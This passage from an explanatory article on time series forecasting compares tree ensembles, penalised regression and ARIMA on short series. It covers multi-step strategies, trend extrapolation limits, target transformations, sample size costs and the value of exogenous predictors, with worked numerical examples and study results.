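The strong predictor ends up with the same coefficient in all three cases, but the methods treat the weak one differently. Real lags are highly correlated. Ridge tends to spread the weight over a group of similar lags, while lasso tends to keep one or two and drop the rest.

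Forecasters usually choose $\lambda$ and $w$ by testing several values on held-out data. In *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) used ten lags in their penalised regression and tried five values of $w$ from 0 to 1.

### Forecasting more than one step ahead

In March's row, lag 1 is February's sales, which the owner doesn't know at the end of December. *Recursive* forecasting uses the model's own February forecast instead. The four-leaf tree above first forecasts 10. Using each forecast as the next lag 1 then gives 20, 4.9 and 15, which reproduces the whole seasonal cycle. *Direct* forecasting fits a separate model for each horizon, using only values available at the end of December.

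Recursion can treat a forecast as a real value without adding error in a linear model, because the model's average output equals its output at the average input. That isn't true of trees. Suppose next quarter's value is equally likely to be 10 or 15, so its forecast is 12.5. Given 12.5, the four-leaf tree forecasts 20 for the following quarter. But it forecasts 20 after a value of 10, and 10 after a value of 15, so the correct forecast is the average, 15.

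Direct forecasting avoids this problem but leaves fewer rows for training. If each model uses the twelve latest known values, the shop has 48 rows for one month ahead, 46 for three and 37 for twelve. Losing two rows matters little for the owner's three-month forecast. Estimating the models separately is probably a bigger drawback, because their errors can differ and the forecasts can jump from month to month for no good reason.

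Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016), in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, simulated one linear and two nonlinear processes, with 2,000 series at each of three lengths (50, 100 and 400 observations). They forecast the series with neural networks and nearest-neighbour models, which average the most similar past cases. Recursive forecasting had the advantage on the short series, and direct forecasting generally had the lowest bias at 400 observations. Overall, they recommended a compromise that trains the model for each horizon on the neighbouring horizons too.

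Evidence from linear models also favours recursion, which economists call iterated forecasting. *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) compared iterated and direct forecasts on 170 monthly US economic series, with at least 120 observations for fitting, at horizons of 3 to 24 months. Iterated forecasts usually had lower squared errors, by modest amounts that grew with the horizon. The main exceptions were wages, prices and money, for which direct forecasts were better when the one-step model had few lags. The discussion paper *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* reports, from theory and simulation, that iterated forecasts are better in small samples and at long horizons, but that direct forecasts can be better if the one-step model is wrong.

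The choice between recursive and direct forecasting is less clear for nonlinear models. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) shows that iterating a nonlinear model can produce more complicated functions than a direct model of the same form. Recursion can therefore have lower bias but higher variance, the reverse of the usual textbook description. The paper's test on real data used a very small neural network. None of these comparisons tested trees, so for a random forest on 48 rows the owner would have to try both methods.

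### Why a tree cannot follow a trend

Because a forest's forecast is a weighted average of past targets, it can't be higher than the highest target or lower than the lowest. This matters for any series that grows. The noiseless series $y_t = 100 + 2t$ for $t = 1$ to 40 ends at 180, and the next value is 182. A table with one lag has 39 rows, with targets from 104 to 180. If a tree's leaves hold five rows, the top leaf contains the targets 172, 174, 176, 178 and 180, and the tree forecasts their average, 176.

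The forecast for period 41 is therefore 176. With 176 as lag 1, the next row falls into the same leaf, so the forecast is still 176 four steps ahead, when the true value is 188. Direct forecasting doesn't help, because the model for four steps ahead has the same five targets in its top leaf.

Smaller leaves reduce the error but can't remove it. With one row per leaf, the tree forecasts 180, the same as the naive forecast. A random forest of such trees forecasts about 179, because random sampling leaves the last row out of more than a third of the trees.

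Boosted trees don't have an exact limit of this kind, because their forecast is a sum and not an average, but in practice they behave much the same. In *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) trained boosted trees on many individual series and then used them to forecast the total of all the series, which was larger than anything in the training data. In 48 fits, no forecast of the total was higher than the largest training target. If the true value is $g$ times the largest training value, a forecast capped at that training value has a percentage error of at least $1 - 1/g$. In the example above, this minimum is 4.3% at four steps ahead, and the tree's error is 6.4%. Islam and Mohammed's errors were far above the minimum even for small gaps. When the total was only 15% larger than the largest series, the error was 34% and the minimum was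 13%.

The limit applies to predictors as well. If next July is hotter than any month on record, a tree makes the same forecast as for the hottest month so far. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) calls this the main weakness of tree ensembles, because owners expand solar plants and the weather can exceed past extremes. *From Tables to Time* (2025) reports the same difficulty with trends for a pretrained neural network that forecasts from tables.

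### How shrinkage weakens persistence

Penalised regression is linear, so its forecasts can go beyond the range of past data, but the penalty causes a different error. Many low-frequency series are persistent, meaning that once they are high, they tend to stay high for a long time. In a regression on lag 1, persistence appears as a coefficient close to 1, and the penalty pulls that coefficient towards zero.

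Suppose the true coefficient is 0.95 and ridge reduces it by 10%, to 0.855. If the series is now 30 above its mean, the correct forecast four steps ahead is $30 \times 0.95^4 = 24.4$ above the mean, but the ridge forecast is $30 \times 0.855^4 = 16.0$. Here the shrinkage adds about 9% to the expected squared error one step ahead but about 23% four steps ahead, because recursion applies the reduced coefficient four times. Tuning $\lambda$ on one-step forecasts can easily miss this larger error.

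With a trend, the error is worse. On the series $100 + 2t$, ordinary regression finds a coefficient of exactly 1 and forecasts 182. If ridge reduces it to 0.9, the forecast falls back towards the historical average while the series keeps rising:

| Period | True value | Tree on levels | Ridge on levels | Either one on differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 182 | 176 | 178.0 | 182 |
| 42 | 184 | 176 | 176.2 | 184 |
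| 43 | 186 | 176 | 174.6 | 186 |
| 44 | 188 | 176 | 173.1 | 188 |

After differencing, every target is 2. The tree's leaf average is 2, and so is ridge's unpenalised constant, so both forecasts are exact.

Modelling changes instead of levels also reduces the damage from the penalty in the persistent series without a trend, because the penalty then pulls the forecast towards "no change" instead of towards the mean. When the target is the change and the predictor is the current level, the true coefficient is −0.05. Shrinking it by 10% gives −0.045, which puts the forecast four steps ahead at 25.0 above the mean, close to the correct 24.4. Even a penalty strong enough to remove the coefficient gives the naive forecast of 30, which is closer to 24.4 than the 16.0 from mild shrinkage in the model of levels.

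### Transforming the target

Differencing is the simplest remedy for both problems, but it makes forecasts more sensitive to noise. If a series is a straight line plus unrelated noise each month, the change from one month to the next contains the noise of both months, so the noise variance doubles. The forecast also starts from the last observed value, so if that value was unusually high, every later forecast is too high.

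*Detrending* avoids this by fitting a line, modelling the deviations from it, and adding the line back. The assumption that the line will continue is a strong one for a series that behaves like a random walk.

Malla and Hu (2026), in *Do stationarity transformations improve time series forecasts?*, compared ten ways of preparing a series, including no transformation, on 18 kinds of simulated series with 220 weekly values. They averaged the results over five models, including LightGBM. On series with a fixed trend, the MASE was 2.79 without transformation, 2.08 with differencing, 1.95 with linear detrending and 1.02 with seasonal differencing. Across all 18 kinds, detrending lowered the MASE from 1.98 to 1.81, but differencing every series raised it slightly, to 2.07.

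Malla and Hu recommend leaving short series untransformed by default because there is too little data to test which transformation works. This advice probably doesn't hold for trees on a trending series. Trees can't follow a trend without a transformation, and Malla and Hu's averages are dominated by four classical models that can.

Whether differencing helps can also depend on the forecast horizon. In *Delta-Based Target Reformulation for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026), predicting the change in electricity demand instead of its level reduced LightGBM's MAPE from 5.57% to 2.67% one hour ahead, but raised it from 7.81% to 8.43% a day ahead.

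Another approach, used by Martínez and Frías, is to subtract the average of each row's lags from its target and lags, then add the average back to the forecast. With five lags, the series $100 + 2t$ has a transformed target of 6 in every row. The last five values average 176, so the forecast is 182. For series that grow by a constant percentage, they also test a multiplicative version that divides by the average.

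To remove the trend, the average has to move along with the series. Dividing by one fixed number, such as the training average, puts many series on the same scale, which can help a pooled model a lot, but each series keeps its trend and a tree still can't forecast above the highest value in its training data. Islam and Mohammed found some evidence of this in their pooled models. With each series divided by its training average, the error on a growing retail total rose from 8.2% one step ahead to 17.9% when they forecast a year recursively. With seasonal differences, it stayed at 10.0%.

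Another option is a tree with *linear leaves*, which fits a small regression in each leaf instead of taking an average. In the top leaf of the example, the regression would find that each value is the previous one plus 2, and forecast 182. On real data, a leaf of five noisy rows gives little information for estimating a slope. Islam and Mohammed tested LightGBM's linear leaves on their out-of-range totals. The linear leaves had no effect when they trained the model on absolute errors, and with squared errors they reduced the error only to between 26% and 70%, depending on the random seed.

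### Random forests against ARIMA on the M4 series

Martínez and Frías measured how much these transformations matter on all 23,000 yearly series in M4, which have between 13 and 835 values each. All the trees used lags 1 to 5 and recursive forecasts, and the study scored each series once, on forecasts of its last six years. In about 76% of the series, those six years include values outside the range of the past values, so an ordinary tree is bound to do badly.

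| Yearly series | Mean MASE | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree, no transformation | 7.902 | 6.579 |
| Single tree, multiplicative | 4.563 | 3.301 |
| Single tree, differencing | 4.020 | 2.667 |
| Single tree, additive | 3.387 | 2.468 |
| Random forest, additive | 3.170 | 2.277 |
| ARIMA | 3.401 | 2.314 |
| Exponential smoothing | 3.444 | 2.329 |

The forest's average error was 7% lower than that of ARIMA with automatically chosen orders. Its median error was only 2% lower, so part of the advantage came from series on which ARIMA did very badly. Differencing did worse than the additive transformation, but Martínez and Frías differenced only the series that failed a statistical test for stationarity, so they may have left some trending series undifferenced.

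The order reversed on the 24,000 quarterly series, with a horizon of eight quarters and lags 1 to 4. The random forest, again with the additive transformation, had a mean MASE of 1.203, compared with 1.165 for ARIMA and 1.161 for exponential smoothing. The study didn't test the monthly series, so it provides little evidence about a shop with 60 months of data. The quarterly result suggests that a random forest with this transformation would be close to ARIMA there but might not beat it.

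On the yearly series, a tree trained on untransformed targets had 2.3 times ARIMA's error, while the same tree with transformed targets did about as well as ARIMA. ARIMA software chooses the differencing automatically, but tree software fits the data as supplied. If a study trains a random forest on the raw levels of a trending series and reports that ARIMA won, much of the gap may therefore come from the missing transformation. This doesn't apply to series that stay within their past range, and the quarterly results show that ARIMA can still beat a forest trained on suitably transformed data. Sample size is another reason ARIMA might win, and Cerqueira and colleagues tested its effect.

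### Adding trees to a linear forecast

The forecaster can also combine the two kinds of model. An ARIMA model forecasts the trend, seasonality and persistence, and a boosted model then predicts the ARIMA model's errors. The final forecast is the sum of the two. On the series $100 + 2t$ the linear model is exact, so the trees have only zeros to fit. Errors from a good linear model don't trend, so the ceiling on the trees' forecasts does little harm.

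For the drinks shop, this could capture the temperature effect described earlier, where sales respond only above 20 degrees. A tree fitted to the straight line's errors can split on temperature and correct them, and the owner doesn't need to know the threshold in advance.

Ben Taieb and Hyndman's *rectify* strategy for forecasting several steps ahead, set out in *Recursive and direct multi-step forecasting* (2012), starts from recursive forecasts and adjusts them with a separate direct model for each horizon. *Boosting multi-step autoregressive forecasts* (2014) uses a linear model for the recursive forecasts and boosting for the adjustments. It reports excellent results against the standard strategies on simulated series and on series from two forecasting competitions.

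A short series gives the trees few forecast errors to learn from. The ARIMA model's errors on its training data are smaller than its real forecast errors, because its coefficients were chosen to fit those months. The owner could collect one-month-ahead errors by rolling the ARIMA forecast forward from month 36, but that would leave only 24 rows for the trees. If the errors look like noise, trees fitted to them will only add variance, and the ARIMA forecast is better without the trees.

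## How the number of observations decides between them

Sixty months of sales give a machine-learning model only 48 rows to learn from if it uses lag 12 as a predictor, because the first twelve months have no value for that lag. If the drinks shop's owner also takes seasonal differences so that a tree can follow the growth in sales, another twelve rows are lost, leaving 36.

### Counting the usable rows

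| Step | Rows left |
|---|---|
| Monthly sales, January 2021 to December 2025 | 60 |
| Take seasonal differences | 48 |
| Add columns for lags 1 to 12 of the differences | 36 |
| Hold out the last year to tune the model | 24 |

Thirty-six rows contain three Januaries, three Februaries and so on. After the hold-out there are two of each.

An ARIMA model loses fewer observations. Even if it takes the same seasonal difference, it can use all 48 remaining values, because the likelihood calculation doesn't need a full set of lags for the earliest ones. It also needs no held-out year. *Fitting models to short time series*, a post on Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, explains that a short series has no observations to spare for testing, and that the AIC can stand in for the squared error of one-step forecasts. Random forests can skip tuning too, since their default settings tend to work well. Martínez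 and Frías used 500 trees and a random third of the lags at each split for every series.

The owner could avoid seasonal differencing by describing the seasons with eleven columns of zeros and ones. That saves twelve rows but adds eleven coefficients, so we need to know how much estimating each coefficient adds to the forecast error.

### The price of a coefficient

The simplest forecast is the average of all past values. Suppose monthly sales vary around a fixed level with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ months differs from the true level by a random error with variance $\sigma^2/n$, and next month's sales include new noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so the forecast's expected squared error is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$. The $\sigma^2/n$ term comes from estimating the model's one coefficient, the level.

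A regression with $K$ coefficients, counting the constant, costs about $K$ times as much. Let $X$ be the table of predictors, $x_0$ the new row, $\beta$ the true coefficients and $\hat\beta$ their least-squares estimates. The forecast misses by

$$y_0 - \hat{y}_0 = \varepsilon_0 - x_0^\top(\hat\beta - \beta)$$

The estimates have covariance matrix $\sigma^2(X^\top X)^{-1}$, and the new noise is unrelated to them. Squaring and averaging gives

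$$\text{expected squared error} = \sigma^2\left(1 + x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_0\right)$$

The second term depends on how unusual the new row is. Summed over the $n$ training rows, it equals the trace of $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top X$, which is $K$, so its average is $K/n$. For a typical new row, then,

$$\text{expected squared error} \approx \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{K}{n}\right)$$

On 60 rows, 4 coefficients add 7% to the squared error and 16 add 27%. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 crates, so that $\sigma^2 = 100$, the errors in squared crates are:

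| Rows | Coefficients | Error on the training rows | Expected error of the next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 4 | 88.9 | 111.1 |
| 36 | 16 | 55.6 | 144.4 |
| 60 | 4 | 93.3 | 106.7 |
| 60 | 16 | 73.3 | 126.7 |
| 600 | 4 | 99.3 | 100.7 |
| 600 | 16 | 97.3 | 102.7 |

The table assumes that the four-coefficient model already contains the true relation, so the other twelve coefficients fit only noise. This lowers the error on the training rows to $\sigma^2(1 - K/n)$. On 60 rows, the larger model's error is therefore 20 squared crates lower than the smaller model's on past data, but 20 higher on the next month. The gap between the two columns is $2K\sigma^2/n$, and the AIC's penalty of 2 per coefficient corrects for it.

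The formula underestimates the error added by estimating coefficients in large models. If the predictors are random and normally distributed, estimation raises the expected squared forecast error by close to $K/(n-K-1)$, which is 37% for 16 coefficients on 60 rows and 84% on 36 rows. This is only approximate when the predictors include lagged sales. The increase is larger still for a month unlike any in the table, such as one with a record heatwave.

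If the owner found three more years of sales, the 36 rows would become 72, and the error from estimating 16 coefficients would fall from 44 to 22 squared crates by the simpler formula. The old rows would then help unless changes in customers' habits since 2018 added more than 22 squared crates of error. The demand-forecasting textbook chapter *Know your time series* advises against discarding data older than five years, because a longer history covers more ups and downs and methods such as exponential smoothing adjust to changes.

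### How much bias a flexible model has to remove

A flexible model wins only if it removes more squared bias than it adds variance. If it has $\Delta K$ more coefficients than the simple model and removes $\Delta B$ of squared bias, it wins when

$$n > \frac{\sigma^2\,\Delta K}{\Delta B}$$

Take again the shop whose sales respond to temperature only above 20 degrees. When sales rise by 6 crates for each degree above that, the best straight line has an average squared miss of 75. Suppose a model with 12 more coefficients follows the bend perfectly, and the noise variance is 100 as before:

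| Extra crates per degree above 20 | Squared bias of the straight line | Rows needed for the flexible model to win |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75 | 16 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 64 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 576 |

With 36 rows, the owner should choose the flexible model in the first case and the straight line in the other two. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise would quadruple every number in the last column. The length at which machine learning starts to beat linear models therefore varies from series to series.

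Trees have no coefficients to count, but we can calculate how much variance estimation adds from the weights $w_t$ that a tree or forest gives to past months. The noise in its forecast has variance $\sigma^2\sum_t w_t^2$. A single tree with five rows in each leaf gives five months a weight of one fifth each, so estimation adds 20% to the noise variance. A forest that spread its weights evenly over twelve months would add 8%, but twelve months are a third of the 36 rows, and some of them will have little in common with the month being forecast. With 1,000 rows, the forest could average 50 similar months and add only 2%. These figures leave out the error from searching for splits, which can be large because the search favours splits that happen to fit the noise.

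Penalised regression lies between the extremes. Ridge with the penalty used earlier divides every coefficient by 1.2 and therefore its variance by 1.44, so 16 coefficients on 60 rows add 19% instead of 27%, plus some bias. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) forecasts monthly changes in the unemployment rate and compares the forecast losses at different penalty strengths. It measures penalty strength by a ratio that is 0 when the forecast is a constant and 1 when there is no shrinkage.

 

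### Minimum lengths for seasonal models

Seasonal patterns require many coefficients. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size Requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, calculated the fewest observations needed to fit a seasonal model. Seasonal exponential smoothing needs 17 months or nine quarters of data, and seasonal ARIMA needs 16 months.

We can recover these numbers by counting what each model has to estimate. Exponential smoothing with a trend has 16 quantities (three smoothing weights, a starting level, a starting trend and eleven free seasonal effects), so it needs at least 17 months. The airline model loses 13 months to differencing, so 16 months leave three values to estimate two coefficients. A regression with a trend and a column for each season has 13 coefficients and needs 14 months. With fewer observations than the minimum, the margins of error for the seasonal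 effects are infinite, according to Foresight (2007), the journal that published the paper.

A model fitted to the minimum number of observations can still forecast poorly. Hyndman and Kostenko say that noisy series need more data and that no simple rule gives the amount. Hyndsight rejects the popular minimum of 30 observations for ARIMA for the same reason. It adds that lasso can estimate a model with more coefficients than observations, but that the model may not forecast well. *Know your time series* warns that with too little data, forecasters are much more likely to find false seasonality than to miss real seasonality.

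In *Bayesian Forecasting Methods for Short Time Series*, de Alba and Mendoza give an example of how badly ARIMA can do with just over the minimum number of observations. They forecast the 1978 total of a monthly series of household electricity use in Iowa City, updating the forecast each month. Their simple Bayesian alternative to ARIMA estimates what share of a year's total usually arrives by a given month, then divides the total so far by that share. If 8% of a year's electricity use falls in January, for example, a January figure of 500 implies a yearly total of 6,250.

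| Training data | ARIMA, MAPE | Simple Bayesian model, MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 7.98% | 1.03% |
| 7 years | 0.53% | 1.16% |

With two years of data, ARIMA's forecast of the total was 5,085 in April and 7,275 in July, and the actual figure was 6,118. With seven years, ARIMA was twice as accurate as the simple model, which did not improve with the extra data. This is only one series and one test year, but the better model changed with the number of observations, which fits the formula. It also means ARIMA isn't the simplest option for a very short series.

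Automatic selection gives ARIMA some protection on short series by choosing few coefficients. Hyndsight reports a test of the automatic algorithm on the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations in the M-competition, a 1982 forecasting contest. The algorithm chose one coefficient for 95 series, two for 15 and three for 2. It chose none for the other 32, which makes the forecast a random walk.

The algorithm doesn't reliably find the true model, though. *Success rates of automated ARIMA fitting* (2015) simulated series in which each value depended only on the one before. The algorithm picked the true model for 29% of series with 20 observations, 39% with 80 and 41% with 10,240. Since the rate barely rises with length, identifying the true model can't be the reason ARIMA forecasts well. A wrong model whose only error is one extra coefficient close to zero loses little accuracy.

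### Eighteen methods on 1,045 monthly series

The best-known evidence that simple models win on short series is a 2018 study by Makridakis and colleagues of 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition. The series are mostly business and economic, and the longest has 144 months. The study fitted eight statistical and ten machine-learning methods to all but the last 18 months of each series, then scored their forecasts for those 18 months. The machine-learning methods were six kinds of neural network, nearest neighbours, support vector regression, Gaussian processes and a single regression tree. The study did not test random forests, boosting or penalised regression.

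For forecasts one month ahead, the results for some of the methods were:

| Method | Squared error on past data, scaled | sMAPE of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 2.30 | 7.12% |
| ARIMA | 2.59 | 7.19% |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.11 | 8.17% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 2.11 | 8.39% |
| Seasonal naive | 3.66 | 8.58% |
| Radial basis function network | 1.66 | 9.57% |
| Single regression tree | 1.74 | 10.28% |

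The regression tree fitted the past data better than every method except the radial basis function network, yet its forecast error was 43% higher than ARIMA's. The seasonal naive forecast had a lower sMAPE than eight of the ten machine-learning methods, although the ranking by MASE is slightly different.

The number of weights may be the reason. The multi-layer perceptron used one to five lags, and its number of hidden units was twice the number of lags plus one, so it had 10 to 78 weights. The average series left about 100 months for training. The formula is too crude for a neural network, because stopping the training early limits how much the weights can adapt, but the error added by estimating up to 78 coefficients from fewer than 100 rows is hard to offset. The best machine-learning method was the Bayesian neural network, which uses assumptions about the likely size of its weights to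 shrink them, much as ridge does.

Data preparation explains only part of the gap. The perceptron's sMAPE fell from 9.15% on the original data to 7.96% after a variance-stabilising transformation and a seasonal adjustment, the lowest of the ten preparations that the study tried. Choosing the preparation by its score on the test months favours the perceptron, but it still lost to ARIMA.

ARIMA stayed ahead of the best neural network over longer horizons. Over the first six months, its sMAPE was 8.93%, the lowest of all methods, compared with 9.39% for the best neural network. Over all 18 months, ARIMA's sMAPE was 11.28% and the best neural network's was 12.09%, but the Theta method, which is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with a drift, did best with 10.89%.

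The study is strong evidence against fitting a neural network or a single tree to one monthly series of about 100 values. It is less informative about random forests. On the yearly M4 series that Martínez and Frías used, a random forest's error was 6% lower than a single tree's. An improvement of that size wouldn't close a 43% gap, but the two studies used different data and preparation, so the comparison is only suggestive. Makridakis and colleagues named series length as a possible reason for their result.

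### Growing the training set from 18 to 1,000 observations

Cerqueira and colleagues tested that explanation in 2019 on 90 series from many fields, each cut to 1,000 observations. They fitted ten methods to the first 18 observations of each series and forecast the 19th, then repeated this to the end of the series, adding one observation at a time. At every step they ranked the methods by MASE on each series and averaged the ranks over the 90 series. Five of the methods were statistical, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive forecast, and five were machine-learning methods, including a random forest and penalised regression.

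Statistical methods ranked better than machine learning methods on short training sets and worse on long ones. Cerqueira and colleagues marked 144 observations on their charts because that was the length of the longest series in the 2018 study. They didn't estimate it as the crossing point, though people often quote it as one. By Hyndman's rule of thumb, the flaws of simple models start to show at a similar length, about 200 observations.

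The ranks of the individual methods, averaged over all training lengths, are less favourable to machine learning than the group result. With ten methods the average rank is 5.5, and a lower rank is better:

| Method | One step ahead | 18 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based regression | 5.11 | 4.95 |
| ARIMA | 5.26 | 4.77 |
| Exponential smoothing | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| Random forest | 5.39 | 5.74 |
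| Penalised regression | 5.54 | 4.97 |
| Seasonal naive | 6.28 | 6.98 |

These averages mostly describe long series, since only about 13% of the training lengths behind them are 144 observations or shorter. Even so, ARIMA ranked ahead of the random forest at both horizons. The seasonal naive forecast caused part of the statistical group's poor results on long series, so Cerqueira and colleagues repeated their charts without it. Rule-based regression, which ranked first for one-step-ahead forecasts, works much like a tree with linear models in its leaves.

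Over 18 steps, machine learning never clearly outperformed the statistical models. If the seasonal naive forecast is left out, the two groups became about equally accurate as the training set grew. The random forest fell from joint third to eighth, while penalised regression rose from eighth to third. This may be because both forecast recursively, which distorts the forecasts of trees but not those of linear models. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that machine learning may need more data or a different strategy for longer horizons.

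The experiment has several limits for someone with a short business series. It used no exogenous predictors, so the flexible models could not gain from effects such as temperature thresholds or price interactions. Every machine-learning method used ten lags, which excludes lag 12, although the study removed seasonality first. The experiment left out boosting and neural networks, and it tuned the machine-learning methods less thoroughly than the statistical software tuned its own models. Average ranks also don't show how large the gaps between methods were. Few businesses have 1,000 monthly observations, which would cover 83 years. The short training sets were the start of much longer series, often of daily or other high-frequency data, and a retailer's 60 months may behave differently.

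### Lowering the cost of estimation

In later results, ARIMA loses on some short series. The random forest of Martínez and Frías beat ARIMA on the yearly M4 series, the shortest of which leave only eight training rows when five lags are used as predictors. The forest probably won because the additive transformation meant it had to learn only departures from the recent level, and because yearly series have no seasonal pattern to estimate.

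A forecaster can also use a better method to estimate a simple model. Maximum likelihood is guaranteed to be close to the best method only when there are many observations, and on short series it underestimates persistence. For a model with one lag and a constant, fitted to $n$ observations, the bias of the lag coefficient $\phi$ is roughly $-(1+3\phi)/n$. The iced tea example has $\phi = 0.7$, so the estimate would be about 0.05 too low on average with 60 months, and about 0.13 too low with 24.

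Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, argue that the main weakness of simple models is often how they are estimated, not the structure they assume. They draw plausible parameter values for a model such as exponential smoothing, simulate many series from each set of values, and train a neural network to produce the best forecast or estimate from a single series. The network can then be applied to a new series without further fitting. It forecast more accurately than maximum likelihood under the same exponential smoothing model, and on the real series of the 1982 M-competition it had the lowest median error of the 21 competing methods. Because the simulated series provide information that one short record lacks, a forecaster can keep a simple structure without incurring the full $K/n$ penalty.

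Training on many real series has a similar effect. In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) returned to the M3 data with larger neural networks from GluonTS, a toolkit for models that learn from many series together. Combinations of these networks beat most of the statistical and machine-learning methods, especially on monthly series and at long horizons, but took far more computing time. The series were the same length as in 2018, so the earlier result depended on fitting each model to a single series.

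More history doesn't always help much. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) predicted a rating of how actively developers maintain software projects, and found that accuracy varied little across combinations of training length and horizon. If a few recent values already contain most of the information, extra rows improve forecasts only slightly.

The most accurate method can change with the horizon even when the number of observations stays the same. In *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a study of Canadian unemployment and inflation, ARIMA was significantly more accurate one month ahead than a random forest, boosted trees and two recurrent neural networks. Six months ahead, the random forest and boosted trees were significantly more accurate than ARIMA. In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, the random forest did relatively worse at the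 longer horizon. Data from one country aren't enough to establish which pattern is more common, but they show that a short horizon can favour ARIMA for reasons other than a short series.

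## What exogenous predictors add when their own future is unknown

A predictor helps only if it reduces forecast error by more than estimating its coefficient adds. If the owner of the drinks shop uses temperature as a predictor, any error in the forecast of March's temperature also carries over into the sales forecast.

### Three kinds of predictor

Forecasters know the future values of some predictors. In December, a shop owner can look up the date of Easter and the number of Saturdays in March, and can decide March's price and discount days. The M5 retail competition gave entrants future prices and holidays, so its comparison of ARIMA with and without predictors covers the favourable case in which those values are known.

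Knowing a predictor's future values doesn't help if the predictor hardly varied in the past. *Investigating Forecasting Models for Pandemic Infections Using Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Komodromos, Malialis and Kolios, 2025) forecasts daily COVID-19 cases in Cyprus and keeps only one overall index of government restrictions, because the individual indices stayed flat for long periods. Likewise, if the shop has charged 12 for a crate for five years, no model can estimate what a price of 10 would do.

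Other predictors lead the target. Suppose the shop supplies hotels, and guests book their rooms three months ahead. December's bookings then help to forecast March's sales, and nobody has to forecast bookings. But if the tourist office publishes its booking figures a month late, the owner only has November's figures at the end of December, which are enough for February but not for March. In general, if a predictor leads sales by $L$ months and its publication lags by $d$ months, the owner needs no forecast of it for horizons up to

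$$h \le L - d$$

The remaining predictors, such as temperature, a rival's prices and the state of the economy, need forecasts of their own at every horizon. These can come from a weather service or a central bank, or from the predictor's past values. Outside forecasts aren't necessarily better. *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Fildes and Stekler, 1999) reviews the long debate among economists over how their large models of the economy compare with simple time-series methods.

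### Ex-post and ex-ante evaluation

An *ex-post* forecast uses the actual future values of the predictors, while an *ex-ante* forecast uses only what the forecaster knew when making the forecast. Rolling-origin evaluation can use either kind. When the owner tests a model on past data, the spreadsheet already contains the temperature for every test month, and it is easiest to pass that column to the forecasting function. The model then forecasts March's sales from March's actual temperature.

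Ex-post forecasts are still useful for separating two sources of error. If a model does well ex post and badly ex ante, it has probably captured the link between temperature and sales, and the temperature forecasts are the problem. But only the ex-ante error shows how far off the owner's real forecasts will be. Liu et al. (2025), in *Tourism demand forecasting in normal and crisis times*, ran both kinds of test on monthly European tourism. But most studies of tourism demand mainly aim to produce accurate ex-post forecasts, according to Song and Zhang (2025) in *Tourism demand modelling and forecasting*.

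Economic data can also leak future information through publication delays and revisions. Statistical agencies usually publish their first estimate of quarterly GDP several weeks after the quarter ends, and then revise it. A file downloaded today lists the revised figure beside the quarter it describes. If a test uses that file's fourth-quarter GDP to simulate a forecast made at the end of December, it uses a figure that had not yet been published and has since been revised. A strict ex-ante test needs *vintages*, which are copies of the data as they stood on each forecast date.

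### When is a forecast of the predictor good enough?

In 1983 Richard Ashley proposed a criterion for deciding whether a forecast of a predictor is accurate enough to use. Suppose sales, measured from their average, follow

$$y = \beta x + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the predictor, also measured from its average, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Without $x$, the best forecast is the average, and the expected squared error is $\beta^2\,\text{Var}(x) + \sigma^2$. With the true future $x$, only the noise is left and the error is $\sigma^2$. With a forecast $\hat{x}$ that misses by $e = x - \hat{x}$, the sales forecast is $\beta\hat{x}$, and it misses by

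$$y - \beta\hat{x} = \beta e + \varepsilon$$

If $e$ averages zero and is unrelated to $\varepsilon$, the expected squared error is $\beta^2\,\text{Var}(e) + \sigma^2$. This is lower than the error without $x$ only if

$$\text{Var}(e) < \text{Var}(x)$$

Both $\beta$ and $\sigma^2$ have dropped out, so a strong effect on sales does not excuse a bad forecast of the predictor. With $\beta = 2$, $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\text{Var}(x) = 1$, the squared errors are:

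| Value of $x$ used in the forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Actual future value | 4 |
| Forecast with error variance 0.5 | 6 |
| Forecast with error variance 1.25 | 9 |

An ex-post test would report an error of 4 in both of the last two cases.

A poor forecast of $x$ can easily have a larger error variance than $x$ itself. Always forecasting the average gives an error variance of 1, but if $x$ is unrelated from month to month and the owner uses last month's value as the forecast, the error variance is 2 and the squared error for sales is 12.

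The criterion is usually called *Ashley's index*. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) turns it into formal tests, one based on a ratio, one on a difference and one on Bayesian methods. Forecasters need such tests because both variances are only estimates on a short series.

The condition assumes, among other things, that the owner knows $\beta$. Estimating it from $n$ months adds roughly $\sigma^2/n$ to the squared error, so the limit on $\text{Var}(e)$ falls to about $\text{Var}(x) - \sigma^2/(n\beta^2)$. With 60 months and $\beta = 2$, the limit is 0.98, barely below 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ it is 0.73, so the temperature forecast has to be more accurate when temperature has a smaller effect.

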